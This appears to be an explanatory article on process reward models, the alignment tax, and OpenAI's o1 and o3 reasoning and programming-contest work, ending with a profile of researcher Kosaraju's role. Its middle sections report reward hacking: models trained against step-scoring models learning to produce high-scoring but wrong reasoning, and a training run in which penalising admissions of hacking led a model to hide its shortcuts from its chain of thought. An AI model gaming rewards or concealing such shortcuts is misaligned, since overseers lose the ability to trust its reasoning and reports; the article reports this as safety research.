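Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and it gives developers a reason to avoid safer methods. Lightman and colleagues say process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is safer than outcome supervision and also did better. They add that nobody yet knew whether this would hold outside maths.

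The experiments show that PRMs are better at choosing between solutions. But no model was trained to write solutions that a PRM would score highly, so the experiments did not test the claim that such a model would reason more safely.

### Selecting solutions and training on the scores

Later work has supported using PRMs to select solutions more than using them to provide rewards for training. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek listed PRMs among the approaches that hadn't worked for it. It said that a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and that a model trained against a PRM will learn to exploit it. It also found it hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels were hard to collect at scale. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

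In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the exploitation directly by training small Qwen models on MATH problems, rewarding them either for right final answers or for the product of a PRM's step scores. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% on MATH-500 when rewarded for answers and 14.2% when rewarded by the PRM. On GSM8K the figures were 71.1% and 31.2%. In a run on especially hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly moved. One high-scoring solution had neatly numbered steps but a basic reasoning error. The damage was much smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, which lost 3.3 points on problems from the AIME (a harder maths competition), 1.2 points on AMC problems, and less than one point on each of the other four benchmarks.

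The experiment shows that a PRM can be useful for selecting solutions and still be a bad target for training. Its PRMs were trained on automatic labels, though, so it doesn't show how easily a model could exploit one trained on PRM800K.

Agrawal and colleagues found a more limited use for process supervision. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from final answers when every attempt fails. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems. They used the PRM only when every attempt failed and relied on final answers otherwise. Compared with training on final answers alone, this raised the smaller model's score slightly on MATH-500, to 41.6%, and from 15.1% to 27.7% on a set of AMC problems.

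### Harder problems and cheaper labels

PRMs also become less reliable as problems get harder. Agrawal and colleagues found that scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. A benchmark called ProcessBench tests this more directly by having a model find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K. It scored 68.2 out of 100 on GSM8K problems and 62.6 on MATH, but 50.7 and 44.3 on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

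The best PRMs generalise at least partly beyond GSM8K and MATH, although *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier findings that PRMs usually fail to do so. In the paper's own comparison, a 72-billion-parameter PRM dropped from 87.3 on GSM8K to 71.1 on the harder of the olympiad-level sets, but its average of 78.3 still beat the 74.1 of the paper's alternative, which translates each step into formal logic and checks it with mathematical software.

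The cost of human labels has turned out to be easier to avoid. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) produced 1.5 million step labels without any human labellers. Their program cuts a wrong solution in half and has a model complete the first half several times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the program treats the first half as sound and searches the second for the mistake. Repeating this finds the first mistake in a 16-step solution in about four rounds, without checking every step. The resulting PRM, combined with a form of weighted voting, raised the score of Google's Gemini Pro on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%. Fan and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step, so a successful completion doesn't prove that the step was correct.

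Fan and colleagues' own method uses no step labels. A model reads a solution, writes a chain of thought about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and judges the solution as a whole. Its reward depends only on that last judgement. Checking the steps helps it judge correctly, so training improves the checking too. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The PRM800K model averaged 56.5, but it started from an older Qwen model, so the comparison isn't a fair test of human labels against automatic ones.

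The ProcessBench score rose by 13.9 points with the chain of thought but only 0.7 without it. One older model got worse at judging steps even as it kept improving at judging whole solutions. The gains were smaller on tasks where a model uses tools, at 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, probably because such tasks often fail because the model left something out, so no single step is clearly wrong.

So checking steps is still useful, but it no longer depends on human labels, and models can learn to do it from outcome supervision. This weakens the paper's case for collecting human step labels more than its case for judging solutions step by step.

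### When training penalises what a model admits

The safety argument assumes that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case where training made that less true. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) to the model's chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the chain of thought was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Both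 figures for unmentioned hacks come from one small run that wasn't part of any released model.

Lightman and colleagues proposed something different. Their labellers judged whether each step was mathematically correct, and a model can't fix a wrong step such as 5x = 6x − 7 by leaving it out, because the rest of the solution depends on it. But a model can delete a sentence admitting to a shortcut, take the shortcut anyway and avoid the penalty.

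The two cases become more alike if a PRM's scores are used as a training reward. The model is then rewarded for writing steps that the PRM scores highly, whether or not they are correct, and the smaller model in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment learned to do this. Lightman and colleagues never trained their generator on the scores, so it had no such incentive.

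## What was Kosaraju's part in OpenAI's reasoning models, and what is the role now?

Lightman and colleagues had used their reward models only to choose between finished solutions. For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning itself. o1 was the company's first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained this way to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and lists Kosaraju, Cobbe and Lightman among o1's 21 foundational contributors.

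After those 21, the list has seven people under leadership, 47 core contributors and more than 90 contributors, followed by programme managers and executives. OpenAI doesn't explain what separates the tiers. "Foundational" may refer to people who joined the work early, when the group was small. The reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to the notes to Latent Space's interview with the former OpenAI researcher Ashvin Nair, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Names within each tier are in alphabetical order by first name, which is why Kosaraju appears near the end. OpenAI doesn't say what each foundational contributor did. Kosaraju isn't named in the separate part of the list for safety work on o1, which covers work such as safety research and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

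Many people from the earlier maths papers went on to work on o1. The 2021 verifier paper had 12 authors, and seven of them are in the research part of the list, including Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 research overall. "Let's Verify Step by Step" had ten, five of whom are also there. It is harder to tell how much o1 drew on their earlier methods.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Giambattista Parascandolo, another foundational contributor, explained the thinking behind o1 in a talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). In 2021, he had asked GPT-3 about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo told it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and correctly added them to get 322.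 But this kind of prompting was unreliable. Training a model to imitate good reasoning was also difficult, because people rarely write down everything they think while solving a problem. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to let the model develop its own way of reasoning.

In the same talk, Ahmed El-Kishky said that o1's training relied on a very large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm and used data efficiently. The resulting chains of thought were longer and better than those from prompting. The model had also learned to notice its mistakes, try other approaches and split hard problems into parts. In one demonstration, o1 had to work out a code from a single example. After several wrong guesses, it found that each pair of letters stood for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so A and E together would mean C.

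OpenAI has not published details such as what o1 was rewarded for or which problems it trained on, so it is unknown whether PRMs played any part. The company also hides o1's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. Noam Brown, a foundational contributor to o1, compared this to keeping a leading model's parameters private in the Sequoia Capital interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

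### From maths problems to o1

In that interview, Lightman gave the clearest account of how the maths work led to o1. By then Lightman had spent most of about two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at maths, and the researchers had built several systems specifically for maths. Then a model trained with the new method scored higher on their maths tests than any of those systems. Its chain of thought also looked different. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, step back and look for another approach. Lightman hadn't expected to see this in a model that only predicts one token at a time.

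The 2021 verifiers worked around GPT-3's inability to correct its mistakes, whereas o1 could correct itself within a single solution. Lightman didn't name the special-purpose systems that the new model beat. The PRM fits the description and could have been one of them. If so, o1's method overtook it. Lightman didn't describe o1's method as growing out of the PRM.

Brown defines a reasoning problem as one where a correct solution is hard to produce but much easier to recognise, which is also one idea behind verifiers. Sudoku fits this definition, but naming the capital of Bhutan doesn't, because extra thinking doesn't help someone who never learned it. Brown thinks this gap between producing and recognising a solution is a big part of why o1 improved so much in science and maths. The researchers had discussed at length how to make models backtrack. Then they let the model think for longer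 as a baseline, and Brown said that backtracking and self-correction emerged almost by themselves.

Alex Wei, a core contributor to o1, mentions in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that he is on another OpenAI team, MathGen. Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Brown prepared an experimental reasoning model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Wei recalled that two years earlier the researchers were often thinking about fifth-grade homework problems, roughly the level of GSM8K. They moved on to AIME problems, which take a person about ten minutes each, and then to olympiad problems, which take about 90. Olympiad answers are proofs several pages long, with no single number to check, and Hsu said the researchers had to find ways to grade them.

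Wei doesn't mention Kosaraju or say when MathGen began. Kosaraju worked on the same subject with Cobbe and Lightman, but that doesn't show that Kosaraju was on the team.

### The programming contests

Kosaraju's most recent paper, written with El-Kishky, Wei and other colleagues, is *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025). It compares three OpenAI systems on contest problems: o1, a specialised version called o1-ioi, and early versions of o1's successor, o3. The team wanted to know whether a model needs a hand-built strategy for each kind of task or can learn a good enough one for itself.

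OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The team gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and entered it under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn points separately. For each subtask, the system followed a procedure that the researchers had designed:

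1. Generate 10,000 programs.
2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs, and run every program on them.
3. Group together the programs that give the same output on every input, since they probably work the same way.
4. Score the programs with a trained scoring model, and lower the scores of those that fail the contest's public tests or the model's own.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

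The system scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model could write enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure didn't include enough of them in its 50 submissions per problem. The 2021 verifiers had a similar problem.

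The researchers later gave o3 the same six problems. They generated about a thousand programs for each whole problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold. It had also learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs.

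The team also simulated recent contests from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The percentiles compare each system with the people who compete there.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
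| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

CodeForces ratings work much like chess ratings. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that competitor A finishes ahead of competitor B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. o3's lead of 510 points over the full o1-ioi system means that it should finish ahead in about 95% of contests. More than half of o1-ioi's own gain over o1 came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests, which is the simplest part of the procedure.

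El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-built strategies for programming. The results support this in that o3 did better without the olympiad procedure than o1-ioi did with it. But o3's training also used much more computation, and the team didn't test o3 with the procedure, so the procedure might still have helped.

o3 still used some selection. According to an appendix, a trained scoring model ranked 1,162 programs per problem for the CodeForces results, and o3 could submit up to ten. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the first one submitted was among them. Ten random picks would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct program. On another problem, seven were correct, but o3 failed to solve it. So the researchers dropped the hand-written rules but kept the basic approach of the 2021 verifiers.

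The paper is unusual in crediting Kosaraju with a specific task. It lists its authors alphabetically by first name, but a contribution statement credits Kosaraju, Lightman, Andre Saraiva and Wenda Zhou with "sampling infrastructure". This normally means the software that runs a model many times and collects what it writes, and o1-ioi needed thousands of programs for every subtask. The statement credits eight other people with the strategy for choosing among the programs, and two with training o1-ioi. But the infrastructure was more than support work. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that researchers who come to OpenAI from universities may be surprised by how many of its problems are engineering problems.

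The best models can now do far more than these contest results show. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* recounts that in 2026 an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years.

### The role now

Kosaraju's latest dated credit at OpenAI is in the announcement of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement names several hundred contributors in a single alphabetical list, without dividing them into tiers or giving their tasks. The list confirms that Kosaraju worked on those models but gives less indication than the o1 list of how much Kosaraju contributed.

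Kosaraju is probably still at OpenAI, although the evidence is about a year old. An undated profile on The Org, online in December 2025, lists Kosaraju as a current member of technical staff, a general title that OpenAI uses for both researchers and engineers. No known report describes a move to another employer. The publication list on dblp, last updated in November 2025, has nothing after the competitive programming paper, but that doesn't suggest a departure, since OpenAI doesn't publish much of its research on new models.

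Less is clear about the main collaborators. Lightman is also on the April 2025 list. Cobbe isn't, but that alone doesn't show that Cobbe had left. Stanford HAI's profile *John Schulman* says that Schulman co-founded OpenAI, co-led from 2022 to 2024 the team that prepared its models for ChatGPT, and then went to Anthropic. The profile, from March 2025 or earlier, is out of date.

Other people have explained this research publicly. Lightman gave the talk on process supervision, and Lightman, Brown, Akkaya, Parascandolo and El-Kishky have all discussed o1. There is no known talk, interview or post in which Kosaraju speaks alone about AI safety or governance, and dblp lists no solo paper by Kosaraju. The argument that process supervision is safer isn't good evidence of Kosaraju's personal views, because it comes from a paper with ten authors who may not all have held it equally strongly.
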